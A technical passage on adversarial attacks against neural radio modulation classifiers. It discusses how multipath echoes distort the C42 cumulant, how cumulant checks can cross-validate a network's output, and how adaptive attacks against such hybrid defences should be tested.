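A single echo that arrives one symbol late with a quarter of the direct path's power multiplies a QPSK signal's $C_{42}$ by (1 + 0.0625)/(1.25)² = 0.68, changing it from −1 to −0.68, the same value as 16-QAM. This happens without an attacker, and a longer window doesn't help. The receiver would have to remove the echo first or use features that allow for it.

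### Cross-checking a network with cumulants

A hybrid receiver can give cumulants to the network as extra inputs, or it can use them to check the network's answer. Extra inputs alone don't force the network to rely on them, and an attacker can still compute gradients through both parts. A separate check is easier to analyse. If the network outputs modulation c, the receiver accepts the answer only when

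$$|C_{42}(x)-C_{42}^{(c)}|\le\tau_c$$

where $C_{42}^{(c)}$ is the value expected for c at the measured SNR and $\tau_c$ is a tolerance chosen for each modulation.

This check could catch some perturbations that fool the network. At high SNR, the values for genuine QPSK fall in a narrow range, so the receiver can set a small $\tau_c$ for it. A 16-QAM signal that a 20 dB perturbation has moved to −0.83 would cross or nearly cross a midpoint threshold, but it would still be 0.17 away from the QPSK value and fail the check. The check can't separate 16-QAM from 64-QAM, because any tolerance wide enough to accept most genuine windows of one would also accept the other.

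The check is a detector, so it has to pass the same tests as other detectors. Attackers can include $C_{42}$ in their loss, since it has a simple derivative. Zhang and colleagues broke an autoencoder detector in a similar way, by fooling the classifier and the detector together. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, give another reason for caution. They built a single perturbation from the frequencies already present in the data, and report that it withstood filtering and common defences that transform an input and compare the results. They tested it on speech recognition and on unintended radio emissions from electronic devices, but not on modulation classifiers.

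Direct tests of such hybrids under adaptive attack are hard to find. Such a test would run PGD on the network's loss, under both L-infinity and L2 limits, while keeping $C_{42}$ within the tolerance for the wrong modulation. It would report successful attacks separately for each pair of modulations, because an average over all pairs could look good because of BPSK even if 16-QAM and 64-QAM remained unprotected. Testing on unattacked signals with echoes would show how often the check rejects a correct answer.
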